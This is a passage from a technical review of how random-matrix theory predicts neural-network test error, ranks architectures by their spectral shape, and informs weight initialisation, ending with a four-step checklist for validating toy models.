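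Another case is the prediction of test error. In *More Than a Toy*, Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022) used residual networks with 18 to 101 layers, some randomly initialised and some pretrained on ImageNet. They represented each image by the derivatives of the network's output with respect to all its weights, the features behind the neural tangent kernel of section 5. They fitted a linear regression on these features, with a penalty λ on large coefficients.

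The estimate of the test error is the training error multiplied by a correction,

[(1/N) Σᵢ λ/(λ + λᵢ)]⁻²,

where N is the number of training images and λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the features' sample covariance matrix. If most eigenvalues are much larger than λ, the regression can fit almost any labels. The training error is then small, and the correction is large. Wei and colleagues proved that this old formula, called generalised cross-validation, approaches the true test error whenever a version of the Marchenko–Pastur law for correlated features holds.

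More than 90% of the predictions were off by at most 0.09, in both relative and absolute terms. Across five combinations of network and data set, the correlation between predicted and actual error ranged from 0.979 to 0.999. An estimate that used the eigenvalues but not the labels, with two parameters fitted to maximise agreement, had a correlation of 0.977 in one case but only 0.080 for a random network on images of clothing.

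Comparing random and pretrained networks shows why eigenvalues alone are not enough to predict test error. Suppose the i-th eigenvalue of the true covariance matrix falls like i^(−1−γ), and the squared component of the target function along the i-th eigenvector falls like i^(−δ). With the best penalty, the test error then falls like N^(−(γ+δ)). Wei and colleagues estimated the following values for a 34-layer network on CIFAR-100.

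| Network | γ (eigenvalues) | δ (alignment) | Predicted exponent | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 0.482 | −0.466 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| pretrained | 0.257 | −0.128 | 0.128 | 0.124 |

Ten times as many images lower the random network's error by about 3% and the pretrained network's by about 25%, although the random network should improve faster with more data, judging by the eigenvalues alone. Pretraining spread the spectrum over more directions but lined those directions up with the task.

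This is the best evidence here that random-matrix theory can describe real networks quantitatively, and it covers both random and trained networks. It applies to regression on fixed features, though, not to training the network itself. On CIFAR-100, the regression had a classification error of 19.0%, compared with 15.9% when Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network. All the networks were residual networks for images, so the tests do not cover other architectures.

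### Scoring architectures by their shapes

Zhu and colleagues rank architectures before training, using the spectral score described in section 2. The score depends only on the shapes and initial variances of the weight matrices.

Kendall's τ measures how well the score agrees with trained performance. It is the share of pairs of architectures ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order. Among 500 variants of the language model BERT, τ was 0.695 for the score and 0.485 for the parameter count. Among pairs whose parameter counts differed by less than 10%, τ was 0.505 for the score and 0.082 for the count. Ignoring ties, the score ranked about 75% of these pairs correctly and the parameter count about 54%. The score also beat the parameter count on such pairs in every other family tested, including two kinds of convolutional network.

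The score can also guide design. Zhu and colleagues searched for the highest-scoring transformer variant within a size limit. After training, the variant they found reached a perplexity of 23.09, against 23.28 for the human-designed version. They used the same method to shrink a LLaMA model from 6.7 to 5.7 billion parameters. Its average accuracy on eight common-sense tests fell from 69.7% to 65.5%, while the best competing method without training reached 63.8%.

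These results test predictions that could have failed, across several architectures. But every ranking is within one family, so comparing scores between a transformer and a convolutional network remains untested. Adding up the layers' scores is also an empirical choice. Taking the lowest layer's score instead gave a rank correlation of −0.17 with accuracy for one family of image transformers. Multiplying the scores worked slightly better than adding them for BERT but much worse for GPT-2.

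Zhu and colleagues use the Marchenko–Pastur law only at initialisation, where it holds, to compute a score from a matrix's shape, so the score does not depend on trained weights resembling random ones. Why the score predicts performance after training is only partly understood. Zhu and colleagues point out that a small change in a singular value affects the score most when the value is 1, close to where the usual initial variances put the bulk of the singular values. A different function that rewarded balanced shapes might predict performance just as well.

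### Copying a spectrum without its directions

If trained networks converge to similar spectra, initialising a new network with that spectrum might reduce the training it needs. This idea motivated Conjecture's search for a distribution to sample from. *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* tested a version of it in July 2026.

It describes three initialisers that imitate the trends in the eleven GPT-2-style models. The first copies the size of each type of matrix at each depth. The second also makes the singular values decay smoothly, with a stronger decay in the earlier layers, and the third also adjusts the sizes to match the trained models more closely. The two baselines are the standard GPT-2 recipe (section 1) and an initialiser that copies all the weights of a Chinese GPT-2 model except the token embeddings. Every model had 24 layers of width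 1024 and trained on about six billion tokens.

| Initial weights | Validation perplexity | Perplexity on WikiText | Accuracy on grammar test |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 21.68 | 51.9 | 80.0% |
| trained sizes | 22.06 | 51.3 | 76.2% |
| trained sizes and decaying spectrum | 22.24 | 53.8 | 80.6% |
| same, sizes adjusted | 21.93 | 52.1 | 80.0% |
| weights of a Chinese model | 21.68 | 49.4 | 80.9% |

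None of the imitated spectra gave a lower (better) perplexity than the standard recipe on the validation data, and training partly overwrote them. The copied weights matched the standard recipe on that data and beat it on WikiText, even though they came from a model of another language.

The experiment used one random seed, so small differences in the table may be noise. The imitated spectra were smooth approximations that lacked the outliers and dips of real ones. The results therefore show that copying the rough shape of a spectrum doesn't help, but a more exact copy might.

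Singular values determine how strongly a matrix stretches, but not which inputs it stretches or where it sends them. Copied weights keep this directional information, which imitated spectra lose. *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (2026) found that fine-tuning largely preserves the leading singular vectors of pretrained language and vision models. The singular values also stayed mostly the same, so this finding alone can't separate their role from that of the singular vectors. It does suggest that fine-tuning for new tasks reuses directions learned in pretraining, which a randomly oriented matrix with the right spectrum would lack.

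*Procedural Core* (2026) studies initial weights for vision transformers that a small recurrent model learned from artificially generated data. These weights have a broader spectrum than those from an ordinary warm-up on the same data. Keeping only the top singular directions sharply reduced their benefit on CIFAR-100, while truncating the warm-up weights had much less effect. The weaker directions evidently matter here. However, truncation removes directions and singular values together, so the experiment doesn't show that a broad spectrum helps by itself.

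### A checklist for toy models

Four tests would have revealed most of the problems with the residual toy model, and they apply to similar claims.

1. Repeat the simulation at several widths, with depth fixed. In the residual model at 16 blocks, the excess kurtosis of the entries falls from about 0.26 at width 256 to 0.06 at 1024 and 0.016 at 4096, while the spectrum keeps its shape. A resemblance that disappears with width depends on the ratio of depth to width and should not be extrapolated.

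2. Vary the depth of both the toy model and the trained network, and fit the match numerically. If effective depth means anything, trained models with 8, 16 and 32 blocks should fit toy models whose depths have the same proportions. The fit should be better than that of a plain chain with a freely chosen number of layers.

3. Train a second architecture on the same data with the same optimiser, then train the first architecture on very different data. To separate architecture from data, both comparisons are necessary. Random labels are a useful extreme case, because they change what the network must learn and leave the inputs alone.

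4. Shuffle the entries of each trained matrix and compute the spectrum again, as Prakash and Martin did in section 7. At width 1024 the entries of the toy matrix P are almost normal, so its shuffled spectrum would be close to a quarter circle. If a trained matrix of this width keeps its long tail after shuffling, extreme weights cause the tail, and the toy model does not explain it.
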